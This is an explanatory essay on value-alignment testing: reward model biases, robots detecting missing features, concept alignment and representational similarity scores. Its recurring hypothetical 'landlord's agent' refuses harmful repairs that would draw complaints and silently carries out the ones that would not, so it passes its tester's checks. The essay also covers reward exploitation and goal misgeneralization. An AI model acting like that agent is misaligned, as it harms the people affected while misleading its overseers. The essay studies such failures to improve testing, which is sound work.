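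*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) suggests that when comparisons don't settle a model's values, the language model that developers start from does. The researchers trained reward models on the same comparisons with the same settings, but built some on Llama and others on Gemma, two families of open language models. The reward models had systematically different values, and the researchers traced the differences back to the original language models.

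Fein and colleagues didn't measure how far a language model picks up its reward model's faults, which also depends on other parts of training. Most of their tests used questions with checkable answers, but questions about values often have none.

### Do the features have to be shared?

Brown and colleagues foresaw the objection that a robot and its tester may not share features, and they give three replies.

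A neural network can learn complicated features, but they won't necessarily be the tester's, as the scratching robot showed. More encouragingly, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* that a system can in principle recover the hidden factors behind people's intended preferences and separate them from misleading ones. The proof assumes that these two sets of factors generate text in a particular way, so a tester who relies on it has to accept that assumption instead of the one about shared features.

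Another reply is that approximate features may be good enough. Brown and colleagues see a hint of this in their driving pilot, where people judged what they saw on a screen while the test used a fixed list of features. Approximate features can produce a useful test, but they are less reassuring when the AI chooses its own actions. Suppose 95 out of 100 harmful repairs would lead to a complaint. The landlord's agent turns down those 95 and carries out the other five, so nobody reports any of the harmful repairs it carries out.

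Brown and colleagues' definition of alignment covers every situation, so rare cases still count. When the agent could have done the job safely but chose to cause harm silently, the tester loses 3 points.

The remaining reply is that a robot can notice when its features don't explain a person's behavior and then ask for help. If this worked reliably, it would solve much of the problem.

### How a robot can notice a missing feature

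The method comes from *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020). The number β measures how reliably a person picks the better option. Researchers usually choose it in advance, but Bobu and colleagues had the robot estimate it. If the person's behaviour looks erratic whatever weights the robot tries, β is low for all of them, and the robot treats this as a sign that the person cares about something it can't represent.

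For example, a person might push a robot's arm to correct its path. The robot works out the smallest push that would have changed its own features by the same amount, and estimates

β = k / (2λ(|u|² − |u*|²))

where u is the actual push, u* is the smallest one, k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is how much people mind the effort. To keep the numbers simple, let k/2λ be 1. If someone pushes with a strength of 5 and the smallest push is 4.9, β is 1/(25 − 24.01), or about 1. If the smallest push is 1, β is 1/(25 − 1), or about 0.04. In that case, most of the person's effort did nothing that the robot could measure, so they were probably trying to change something else.

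Bobu and colleagues tested the idea with 12 people who guided a robot arm holding a cup of coffee. The robot's features included the cup's distance from a table and from a laptop, but not its distance from people. When the researchers asked participants to protect the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the correct weights. When the researchers asked participants to keep the coffee away from their own bodies, the robot's confidence was low, as it should have been.

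In another study, 12 people corrected the robot while it worked. When they corrected something outside its features, a robot that estimated β ended up closer to what they wanted than one that trusted every correction. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) extends this approach by having the robot stop adjusting its weights and learn a new feature from the person if β falls below a threshold.

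Low confidence doesn't identify what is wrong, however. Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a robot that learned to avoid a laptop in one place and then meets it in another. It has the right feature, but the feature doesn't work in the new position. If the robot learned a new feature after every such failure, its list of features would keep growing, and the extra ones would create new accidental correlations. Their method checks whether an existing feature would explain a person's correction if the laptop were back in its old position. It worked in a simulation with two objects, on the assumption that people correct one feature at a time.

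### When the wrong feature fits

Bobu and colleagues also found a case where the alarm does not go off. They moved the starting position and again asked people to keep the coffee away from their bodies. Some of the paths people chose happened to avoid the laptop as well. The robot concluded with high confidence from one of these paths that the person wanted to protect the laptop.

Bobu and Peng (2022), in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, call this feature confusion. The person's input is about something the robot doesn't represent, but the robot's existing features explain it well anyway. They expect the problem to be worst in systems with highly expressive representations, because these offer more ways to explain any input. A large language model is far more expressive than a robot with three features, so the method may work least well on language models, where testers most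 need it.

The landlord's agent is a pure case of feature confusion. As long as harmed tenants always complain, "complaint recorded" explains the tester's answers as well as "harm" would. The agent would estimate β to be just as high and would have no reason to ask anything.

Now suppose that the tester rejects a repair that would cause unreported harm. The agent's features don't distinguish this repair from a harmless one, since both have t = 1 and c = 0. The tester prefers the harmless repair to doing nothing but prefers doing nothing to the harmful one, and no weights on t and c can produce both answers. With its current weights and β = 1, the agent would expect the tester to choose doing nothing over the harmful repair only 1/(1 + e²), or 12%, of the time. One such answer could be a slip, but three in a row would have a probability of about 0.2%, so β would fall.

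So a robot can detect the missing feature, but only after someone has given it a case that separates harm from complaints. Bobu and Peng similarly write that any single input may fit some combination of the robot's features, but with enough varied input, no combination will fit all of it. They leave open how to get input that is varied enough.

A tester can apply the same reasoning to the AI. The landlord's agent refuses a harmful repair when the tenant complains and accepts one when the tenant doesn't. The two cases have the same t and h, so no weights on the tester's features explain both answers. The tester can tell that some other feature affects the agent's answers, even without knowing what it is. The test only needs to include groups of cases that match on everything the tester can name and differ in as many other ways as possible.

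### Tests that separate features

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses a version of this idea in training. A language model lists the qualities that ought to matter in an answer, then writes pairs of answers that differ in just one of them. It also writes pairs that differ only in other respects, which the reward model is trained to score as ties, so nobody has to list the misleading features. The method raised average accuracy on RewardBench, an earlier version of the benchmark, by up to 5.4%. But the method depends on the language model's list of qualities. If that model also failed to distinguish harm from complaints, it would write pairs in which the two changed together.

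A small amount of variation in training can be enough for an agent to learn the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues greatly improved their CoinRun agent by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent that had only seen coins in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. But an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to find cheese in the corner of a maze kept relying on the corner until they spread the cheese over quite a large area.

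Testers can also choose the comparisons likely to reveal the most. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) introduces six small tasks with misleading features. In one, an agent carries a glass of water to a goal square. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops, so in good recordings, still water coincides with reaching the goal. The paper's method picks the recordings whose ranking would most reduce the reward model's uncertainty. On a version of this task with lava in the way, it roughly doubled the average score, from 8.7 to 17.7. The statistical evidence is fairly weak, with five runs per task, and on one task no method did well. The method also chooses from existing recordings, so it can't separate two features that always occur together in those recordings.

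An adversarial test looks for cases where features that usually occur together don't. One way is to train an agent to maximize the learned reward and watch what it does, as Tien and colleagues did. They could see that a spinning arm wasn't reaching for anything without having thought of joint speed in advance. This works when failures are visible, but the landlord's agent would produce a tidy list of finished jobs and no complaints.

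Finding a failure this way doesn't guarantee that it can be fixed either. Tien and colleagues labelled recordings of the robot's latest behaviour, added them to the training data and retrained, and repeated this 50 times. The robot still did badly, even though the network scored well on comparisons. Adding a penalty for straying from familiar situations made the results worse, because the robot learned to exploit the penalty too.

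Moving the coin exposed the CoinRun agent's goal, but the researchers first had to suspect that the coin's position mattered. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to reduce this guesswork by predicting an agent's goals in new settings from its training history. So far its agents have learned to pursue only one or two kinds of object.

Software can help find features the tester hasn't thought of. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated possible explanations for a reward model's scores on 50 pairs of answers, checked them by altering the answers, and ended up with six candidate biases. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) studied language models that act as judges, using more than 27,000 pairs of answers and no starting list of suspected biases. But it compared methods partly by how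 interpretable their features were, and a feature that people can't put into words would do badly by that standard even if it drove many of the judge's choices.

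## Must concepts be aligned before values can be?

The methods so far look for unwanted features one at a time. Some researchers would rather get an AI to use human concepts before anyone tries to align or test its values. They call this concept alignment, meaning that a person and an AI use the same concepts, whether or not they share values.

In *Concept Alignment*, Rane and colleagues argue that concepts must be aligned before values because people with different concepts may be unable to compare their views. They imagine an Aristotelian and a Newtonian discussing motion. For the Aristotelian, motion includes changes of quality, such as a leaf turning brown, while the Newtonian is thinking about projectiles. Neither can use their own standards to judge the other's claims, so they would struggle to agree on which questions physicists should study.

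Shared concepts wouldn't end arguments about values. People argue about values too, but they have laws and elections to manage their disagreements, and they start out with similar ideas about the world. The programme aims to make talking to an AI in ordinary language work as well as talking to another person. For a word like "apple", psychologists would find out what a reasonable adult knows about apples, including that some are green, and developers would hold the AI to that standard. The AI would also have to adjust its concepts in conversation, as people do. Rane and colleagues doubt that training on human feedback is enough, because it targets an AI's behaviour and nobody knows exactly how it affects the AI's concepts.

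### Reading someone's values from their route

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues state the argument mathematically in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023). They start from the idea of a construal, the simplified picture of a situation that someone uses to plan. People leave out details to save effort. For example, someone may stand in a bike lane without noticing that it is one. An observer who assumes they noticed everything could conclude that they want a bicycle to hit them.

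Working out a reward function from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. The standard method uses the rule

P(R | path) ∝ P(path | R) × P(R)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". A reward function R becomes more probable if someone with that reward function would have been likely to take the path that the observer saw. To calculate this, the observer normally assumes that the person knows where every action leads. Rane and colleagues have the observer infer the person's construal, C, at the same time:

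P(R, C | path) ∝ P(path | R, C) × P(R, C)

In their example, Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. An observer watches her on three walks. On one, the bakery is easy to reach, and she goes there. On the other two, it is inside a courtyard, and the only way in is through an unlocked building. Alice thinks the building is locked, so she settles for fast food.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that people take the route that fits their preferences and construal 95% of the time, and that the observer starts with no opinion. An observer who assumes that Alice knows about the unlocked building has seen her pass up the bakery twice and choose it once. The probability of those choices is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.002, if she prefers the bakery, and 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.045, if she prefers fast food. This observer therefore thinks there is only a 5% chance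 that she prefers the bakery. An observer who allows for her not knowing about the building can also consider that she prefers the bakery but doesn't know about the building. Her choices would then have a probability of 0.95³, or about 0.86, so this observer ends up about 90% sure that she prefers the bakery.

### A bound on the damage

How much could it cost to ignore construals? Rane and colleagues use a formula from earlier work by Viano and others:

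gap ≤ γ · R_max / (1 − γ)² × mismatch

The gap is the difference in total reward, on the real task, between an AI that took the person's construal into account when learning from them and one that didn't. R_max is the largest possible reward for a single step, and γ is the discount, so each step counts γ times as much as the one before. The mismatch is the sum of the errors in the person's probabilities for all the outcomes of one action, the one whose results they are most wrong about. If a door always opens but someone thinks it sticks 5% of the time, they are off by 0.05 on "opens" and by 0.05 on "sticks", so the mismatch is 0.1.

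With a discount of 0.9 and a maximum reward of 1, the bound for this door is 0.9 / 0.01 × 0.1 = 9. Total reward can't be more than 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 in size, so it lies between −10 and 10. A slightly wrong belief about a single door could therefore, in principle, reduce total reward by nearly half of that range.

The bound is so loose that it soon becomes uninformative as the mismatch grows. Alice is certain that an open building is closed, so the mismatch is 2, the largest possible. The bound is then 180, although no two AIs could differ by more than 20.

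Rane and colleagues call the bound tight, meaning that the worst case can actually reach it. The formula also guarantees that there is no gap when there is no mismatch, but it doesn't show that any particular mismatch does harm. If the unlocked building led only to a car park, Alice's mistake would be just as large but might do no harm. Calling concept alignment a prerequisite would require a lower limit on the damage, and the formula gives only an upper limit.

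### The maze study

Rane and colleagues therefore tested for this damage in a simulation. They built three small mazes out of blocks, some with a light-blue notch that a walker could pass through. Each maze had a pink goal and a yellow goal. Each simulated walker preferred one of the goals, and either knew it could pass through the notches or treated every block as solid, which makes four scenarios.

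In the hard scenario, which is Alice's, a walker who prefers pink but doesn't understand notches reaches the pink goal in one maze and settles for yellow in the other two. A program that inferred only rewards concluded with high confidence that this walker preferred yellow. A program that inferred rewards and construals together correctly concluded that the walker preferred pink, and it did about as well as the simpler program when the walker understood the notches.

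The researchers then showed the same routes to 100 people. In the hard scenario, 70% of them correctly said that the walker preferred pink. In the other three, 98% or 99% were right. People's judgements had a correlation of 0.97 with the joint program's and 0.76 with the reward-only program's.

Each correlation is based on only four pairs of numbers, one per scenario, which is far too few to show that 0.97 is better than 0.76. The hard scenario is more informative, because the reward-only program failed outright there while most people didn't. However, the instructions had told participants that some walkers might not be paying attention to the notches and so might think a goal was out of reach. The study shows that people can reason about someone else's construal after a strong hint, though 30 of the 100 still got the hard case wrong.

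Rane and colleagues also made the task easier for the programs by writing the two possible construals into the joint one beforehand. They acknowledge that real situations have countless features and that a hard-coded list like theirs wouldn't be enough.

The paper's title also goes further than its experiment supports. The joint program keeps its own accurate map of the maze and works out that the walker is using a different one. This supports the claim that an observer needs to know which concepts someone is using, but not that the two must use the same ones.

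### A formula for matching representations

If concepts do have to match, someone has to say what counts as a match. In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, Bobu and colleagues propose a formula. They want a robot's representation to capture everything relevant to the task and nothing else, and they want people to be able to teach it without much effort and understand it afterwards. With φ_H for the person's representation and φ_R for the robot's, they define alignment as

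−min_F Σ ‖F·φ_R(s) − φ_H(s)‖² − λ · (size of φ_R)

F is a table of weights that turns the robot's numbers into an estimate of the person's. The formula uses the table with the smallest total squared error over all situations s, then subtracts that error and a penalty λ for every number in the robot's representation from zero. A score closer to zero is better. If the robot measures time in seconds and spills in litres while the person thinks in minutes and millilitres, F rescales the numbers and the error is zero.

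F has to be simple because the robot learns it from examples that people have to supply, and a complicated map would need too many. The penalty is meant to discourage irrelevant features, like the joint speed that misled Tien and colleagues' reaching robot.

In the example of the landlord's agent, the tester's features are t (job done) and h (harm), and the agent's are t and c (complaint recorded). Over the six outcomes in the earlier table, the best estimate of h from the agent's features is 0.25t + 0.5c, which leaves a total squared error of 1.5. The formula therefore gives the agent an alignment of −1.5 − 2λ. An agent with features t and h would score −2λ, and one with t, h and c would score −3λ.

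If we leave out the last two outcomes, where harm and complaints differ, copying c gives h exactly, the error falls to zero, and the landlord's agent scores −2λ, the same as an agent with the right concept. In principle the sum covers every situation, but people can only label a sample, so this measure can fail on the same unrepresentative cases as a preference test.

Because of the penalty, a large system such as a language model, whose activations contain thousands of numbers, would get a very poor score even if F could recover every human concept from them. Bobu and colleagues also want robots to be able to teach people, for instance about a useful tool that only the robot can see, but the formula would penalize the robot for representing that tool.

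A review of more than 100 papers on robot learning concluded that better alignment nearly always takes more human effort. It doesn't offer a practical way to find the best representation. In one experiment it describes, features that a person taught one at a time had a third of the alignment error of raw observations, but this advantage disappeared when the learned features were noisy.

### Do human-like concepts help an AI learn values?

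Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested this more directly. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or refusing to pay for a taxi. One group of people rated how similar the actions were, and another group scored each action from 0 to 100 on ten scales, including morality, fairness and honesty.

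The researchers then gave a simple learning program a fixed set of similarity ratings as its representation of the actions. In each of 1,000 rounds, the program chose one of ten actions and received a reward close to the human score for that action. Afterwards it had to choose among actions it had never tried.

Similarity matters here because the program uses it to guess the scores of new actions. In the simplest case that Wynn and colleagues work out, it has learned the scores y₁ and y₂ of two actions, and predicts

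a(y₁ + y₂) / (1 + b)

for a third, where b is the similarity between the two old actions and a is the similarity of each to the new one. Suppose both old actions scored −3 on a scale from −3 to 3, b is 0.5 and people would put a at 0.6. The prediction is 0.6 × (−6) / 1.5 = −2.4, so the program expects the new action to be bad. If the program's own a is only 0.2, it predicts −0.8 and is much less wary. An equally large error in b, raising it to 0.9, changes the prediction only to about −1.9. What matters most is whether the AI sees the likeness between the cases it has learned about and the ones it hasn't met.

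Wynn and colleagues took similarity ratings of actions from 20 language models and had a program use them to learn values such as morality and fairness. The closer a model's ratings were to people's, the better the program did on actions it hadn't tried, with a correlation of 0.63 for morality and 0.35 for fairness. As a control, the program judged similarity by the length of each action's description. It then chose bad actions about 594 times in 1,000 rounds while learning morality, compared with 38 times when it used people's ratings.

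The benefit didn't extend to every scale. When the scale was difficulty, models with more human-like ratings did no better on untried actions. Wynn and colleagues suspect this is because an action's difficulty depends too much on who does it. All the ratings came from English-speaking internet users in the United States.

In a further experiment, nine language models chose the actions themselves, and the effect almost vanished. The correlation between how human-like a model's similarity ratings were and how much reward it earned was 0.1. Most of the models averaged less than one bad action per run, although even GPT-4's similarity ratings, which were the closest to people's, correlated with them at only about 0.4. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that concepts must be aligned before values can be. Wynn and colleagues call representational alignment "helpful (although not sufficient)",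 but they think the task was too easy for models that developers had already trained on human preferences.

### Letting people inspect the concepts

Newer work tries to build systems whose concepts a person can check before relying on their answers. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) starts from a type of image classifier called a concept bottleneck model. This model first decides which concepts on a list, such as "blond hair", apply to a picture, and then bases its answer on those concepts. But what it labels "blond hair" might be something in the background.

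Their version learns a set of example image parts, called prototypes, and attaches concepts to each one. A person can read the result as a table where each row has a picture and the concepts attached to it. If "red" appears in two rows, "red" means "looks like either of these pictures" for this system. A classifier that had confused wolves with snow would have a row labelled "wolf" with a picture of snow.

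People can also correct the table. The researchers trained a system on coloured digits with some wrong labels, and it learned some wrong rows. Correcting those rows raised its accuracy at recognizing concepts from 92.8% to 97.8%, and deleting them raised it from 92.9% to 96.9%. On photographs of celebrities, the system was somewhat less accurate than an ordinary bottleneck model (78.5% compared with 81.3%). Adding more prototypes makes a system more accurate but gives people a longer table to check.

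This puts the concept-first programme into practice, but it suits concepts that people can recognize in a picture. A broken promise has no obvious picture, and a photograph of the landlord's frail tenant wouldn't show whether the heating was on. People also supply the list of concepts, so the table can show that a system misapplies "harm" but can't add a concept that nobody thought of.

### The case against putting concepts first

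People cooperate all the time without having the same concepts, which counts against the strict version of the claim. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked nearly 1,800 Americans questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. People gave the same answer to a repeated question 88% of the time, so they weren't guessing, but two people chosen at random agreed only about half the time. The researchers sorted people into groups with similar patterns of answers and estimated that even common concepts have at least ten to thirty versions. The chance that two people share a version was between 14% and 70% for animals, and between 13% and 33% for politicians.

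People don't notice these differences. They typically expected about two-thirds of others to give the same answer as they did, even when almost nobody did. So an AI developer has no single φ_H to align a system with, and testers may not realize that their concepts differ.

These differences matter less than you would expect from the numbers. In a second experiment, people disagreed about whether seals are graceful, but nearly all agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers. People who disagree about whether seals are graceful can still work happily together at a seal sanctuary.

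Kabbach and Herbelot (2021), in *Avoiding Conflict*, conclude from such cases that speakers may not need shared concepts to communicate. It may be enough for their concepts to be compatible, so that they can talk without running into a conflict. The researchers modelled speakers as maps of word meanings built from different collections of text, and found that they could often bring two maps closer together by using dimensions that didn't match. But choosing dimensions that better fit a set of similarity ratings didn't reliably bring the maps as a whole closer together, which is less reassuring for testers. The modelled speakers also never had to carry out a task together, so the experiment can't show how much compatibility is enough when something is at stake.

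Differences in concepts can even be useful. Takahashi (2026), in *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others*, argues that people with different ways of seeing the world detect different errors. In a public controversy, one person may see a safety risk while another sees a threat to civil rights. An AI with exactly its tester's concepts would have the same blind spots. Takahashi describes alignment as "processability, not agreement", meaning that each side should be able to take in what the other has noticed. The proposal is theoretical, and it still requires a map from one side's representations to the other's and some account of what the mapping loses.

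A more precise version of the objection is that an AI needs only the distinctions that matter to a decision. If the AI represents two situations identically, it must be acceptable to the tester that the AI treats them identically. As long as that condition is met, the AI's concepts can differ from the tester's. For example, a robot that thinks in terms of undetached rabbit parts instead of rabbits will still steer around rabbits.

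The landlord's agent fails this condition because it has to treat a harmless repair and a silently harmful one the same way. On the tester's scale, accepting the harmful one loses 1 point compared with doing nothing, and refusing the harmless one loses 2. If one such repair in 20 is harmful, accepting them all loses an average of 0.05 points per repair, which a tester might tolerate if the harm were minor.

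This condition is weaker than concept alignment and probably closer to what most testers need. But it still requires some concept alignment, because to know which distinctions matter, the developer has to know what the tester values, in terms that the AI can represent. The list of distinctions that matter may also grow when the AI takes on new kinds of work.

Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Dimensions of Disagreement*, separate disagreement in judgements from differences in representation, and argue that neither is necessary or sufficient for the other. Early astronomers disagreed about whether the Earth or the Sun was at the centre of the universe, but both groups made similar predictions about where the planets would appear. The difference hardly mattered for finding Mars in the sky, though it would matter a great deal for planning a journey there.

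### From reading a person to testing an AI

The maze study is about an AI working out what a human values. A value test reverses these roles, and some of the study's lessons apply to it better than others.

A tester who sees the landlord's agent accept some harmful repairs and refuse others might decide that it cares about harm, but not quite enough. The tester would be making the same mistake as the observer who thinks Alice likes fast food.

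The cure also works here if the tester is considering the right explanation. Suppose the tester thinks the agent's "harm" is equally likely to mean harm or a recorded complaint. Cases where harmed tenants always complain leave the odds at 50–50. Under the earlier choice formula with β = 1, an agent with the tester's concept would accept a repair that harms tenants who don't complain 27% of the time, and an agent that goes by complaints would accept it 88% of the time. After one acceptance, the tester should be 77% sure that the agent goes by complaints, and after three, 97% sure.

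But in the maze, the program observing the walker knew about every notch, and only had to consider that the walker might have missed them. An AI may make distinctions its tester has never thought of, and the tester can't include those in a list of possible construals. Oktar and colleagues point out that people usually estimate how others see things by starting from their own view. This works fairly well between similar minds in familiar areas, but much less well for an AI working on something like protein folding.

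The 100 participants were in some ways more like testers than the programs were, because they were humans interpreting a simulated agent's behaviour. Nearly a third of them misread the hard case despite the hint.

Alice also had no reason to walk in a way that suited her observer, so her odd route to the fast-food restaurant was a clue that she saw the street differently. Developers train language models on human judgements, and Oktar and colleagues worry that this removes the disagreements that would reveal a difference in concepts. An AI that had learned always to go where its tester expected would not take an odd route, even if it saw the street differently.

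## Can similarity scores show that concepts match?

If an AI groups situations differently from its tester but always answers as the tester expects, the difference won't show in its answers but might show in its activations. A tester could give the same situations to the AI and to some people, and check whether both treat the same ones as alike. Researchers have several scores for this, called measures of representational similarity. They are easy to calculate, but an AI can score high and still lack the one concept the tester cares about.

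The parts of two representations rarely correspond. One network might turn the description of a repair into 768 unlabeled numbers and another into 4,096, and a person doesn't supply a list of numbers at all. Most scores therefore compare relations between inputs. If two systems match, and a gas leak is more like a broken stair than like a faded wall in one, the same should be true in the other.

### Four scores

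Suppose the tester has n inputs. X is a table with a row for each input and a column for each number in the first system's representation, and Y is the corresponding table for the second system. The tester first subtracts each column's average from every entry in that column.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, measures how different each pair of inputs is within each system. Fifty inputs make 1,225 pairs. The score is

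RSA = rank correlation of D_X and D_Y

where D_X and D_Y are the two lists of differences. It is 1 if both systems put the pairs in the same order, from most alike to least alike. People's similarity ratings can replace one of the lists, so the method also works for comparing a model with people.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) became a standard tool after Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing networks. In its simplest form, linear CKA, it is

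CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where XᵀY records how strongly each column of X varies with each column of Y, and ‖ ‖ means squaring every entry of a table, adding up the squares and taking the square root. The score runs from 0 to 1. The formula looks as if it compares columns, but Kornblith and colleagues show that it gives the same result as comparing the two systems' tables of similarities between inputs.

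Procrustes similarity treats each representation as a cloud of points. It turns one cloud until it fits the other as closely as possible, then measures the remaining gap:

d² = smallest value of ‖X − YQ‖²

where Q can be any rotation or reflection. If the tester first scales both clouds to size 1, d² runs from 0 for a perfect fit to 2.

Mutual nearest neighbours uses only the inputs closest to each other. For each input i, the tester finds the k nearest inputs in each system, N_X(i) and N_Y(i), and calculates

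mKNN = average over i of |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

With k = 10, two systems that share three neighbours per input on average score 0.3.

Each score stays the same under some changes to a representation, so it can't detect those changes.

| Score | What it compares | Changes it can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | The order of all the differences between inputs | Any distortion that keeps the order |
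| CKA | The similarities between all pairs of inputs | Rotation, reflection and scaling everything equally |
| Procrustes | The positions of the inputs after the best rotation | Rotation and reflection, and equal scaling if both clouds start at size 1 |
| mKNN | Which inputs are nearest to which | Any distortion that leaves each input with the same k neighbours |

It makes sense to ignore rotation, because a network can spread the same information across its numbers in many ways. Kornblith and colleagues considered also ignoring every other reversible linear change, such as stretching some directions and shrinking others. They prove that such a score is useless once a representation has as many independent numbers as there are inputs, because all such representations then get the same score. A language model with thousands of activations would far exceed that limit if a tester used 50 scenarios.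 The alignment formula that Bobu and colleagues proposed has a related weakness, because with so many activations its table of weights F can usually reproduce a person's features exactly on the sample, whatever the AI represents.

### A high score with the concept missing

Suppose system A represents each repair by two uncorrelated features, u and v, with variances of 9 and 1. System B represents only u. For the landlord, u could be the cost of a repair and v could be whether it harms a tenant.

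Using variances in place of sums, which doesn't affect the result, XᵀY has the entries 9 and 0, so its squared size is 81. XᵀX has 9 and 1 on its diagonal, so its size is √(81 + 1) = √82. YᵀY is just 9. The score is

CKA = 81 / (9 × √82) ≈ 0.994

B can't distinguish a harmful repair from a harmless one that costs the same, but it gets an almost perfect score. A third system that represents only v would score 1/√82, or about 0.11. A tester who cared about harm and used CKA to choose between B and this third system would pick the wrong one. The formula squares the features' variances, so a 9 to 1 ratio becomes 81 to 1.

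Procrustes does slightly better, but its d² for A and B is about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 2, which is still close to a perfect fit.

The mutual nearest neighbours score depends on the number of inputs. Let v be +1 for half the repairs and −1 for the other half. When there are enough repairs that each has many others at almost the same cost, a repair's nearest neighbours in A all match it on harm, but only half of those in B do. The score is then about 0.5, which should alert the tester. With only a few repairs, the nearest ones are further apart in cost, so harm has less influence on which are nearest, and the score rises.

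Real networks behave in much the same way. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, took the last layer of BERT, an early language model, and deleted its directions of variation, starting with the smallest. For comparison, they measured the difference between two copies of BERT that varied only in their random starting point. They had to delete 97% of the directions before CKA showed a change bigger than that. By then, a simple classifier reading the layer could tell positive film reviews from negative ones only 63% of the time, down from 80%. Guessing would give 50%. Procrustes detected the damage after about 85% of the directions were deleted, when accuracy was 70%.

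By contrast, *Geometric Stability* (2026) reports an experiment on artificial data in which removing only the largest direction lowered CKA from 1 to 0.273.

Scores that compare a network with the human brain can be just as concentrated in a few dimensions. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, compared image networks with brain scans and found that they could reduce each network to fewer than ten dimensions with little effect on its similarity to the brain. These are the dimensions that most networks share. A network could therefore lose nearly everything else it represents and still score about the same.

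A value concept could easily be one of the small directions. Descriptions of repairs differ in topic, length and wording, and whether a tenant is silently harmed may account for very little of the variation.

### The Platonic hypothesis

Testers would have less to worry about if all capable systems ended up with the same representation of the world. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, pictures and text are the shadows, and the networks learn to represent the reality that produces them.

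"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 image networks and found that the ones that could do more tasks had more similar representations. It then compared image networks with language models by giving the image networks pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. The similarity score, mutual nearest neighbours, measured how much the two kinds of model overlapped in which items they placed close together. Better language models overlapped more with the image networks, although they had learned from text alone.

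One of their explanations is that few representations work well for many tasks at once, so training on more tasks leaves fewer possibilities. They also note that systems with different senses may never converge completely, since touch, for example, can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that part of the apparent convergence comes from model size. Larger models are usually wider, meaning that each layer has more numbers. If the inputs stay the same, more of these numbers correlate by chance, so the CKA of two unrelated representations grows roughly in proportion to width divided by the number of inputs. They prove that in a simple case where the true CKA is 0.25, the measured score approaches 1 as the representations get wider.

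Larger models also have more layers. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 30 layers each give 900 comparisons, while two with 10 layers each give only 100, so the larger pair has more chances of getting a high score by luck.

Their remedy is to shuffle. The tester randomly re-pairs the pictures and captions, which destroys any real relationship, then repeats the entire calculation, including the search for the best pair of layers. After a few hundred shuffles, the tester takes a threshold τ that chance alone rarely exceeds (in their experiments, no more than 5% of the time) and rescales the original score s:

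calibrated score = max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0)

If the best CKA is 0.40 and the threshold is 0.25, the calibrated score is (0.40 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.20. If the best CKA is 0.24, the calibrated score is 0 because 0.24 is below the threshold.

The mutual nearest neighbours score needs much less correction. If each input has k nearest neighbours among n inputs, two unrelated representations share k/(n − 1) of those neighbours on average, however many dimensions they have. With 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs, that is 10/1,023, or just under 0.01.

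Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairings of a language model with an image network. Before calibration, CKA scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's capability. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and the scores' steady rise with model size had largely disappeared. For Procrustes the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, but for mutual nearest neighbours it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a more modest Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks are converging on which inputs are neighbours. They found no agreement between networks on the distances between inputs, even among close neighbours.

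### Which structure do models share?

Mutual nearest neighbours compares small neighbourhoods and disregards distances, while CKA compares the whole set of inputs and uses distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two differences with a design that covers all four combinations of neighbourhood or whole set, with or without distances.

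To compare the whole set without using distances, they drew a minimum spanning tree for each system. This is the shortest set of links that joins all the inputs. The score is the share of links that appear in both trees. On 204 pairs of models, this score rose with capability much as the mutual nearest neighbours score did, and the two had a rank correlation of 0.968.

They then made both scores stricter by giving a shared link less credit when its lengths in the two systems differ. The credit is

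e^(−|log(length in X / length in Y)| / τ)

where τ now sets the tolerance. With τ = 1, a link that is 10% longer in one system gets a credit of 0.91. With τ = 0.1, it gets 0.39.

| Tolerance τ | Share of the neighbour score that remained | Share of the tree score that remained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The scores were bound to fall as the test got stricter, but they also rose less steeply with model capability. You and colleagues conclude that models are converging on which inputs go together, both locally and across the whole set, but much less on how far apart those inputs are.

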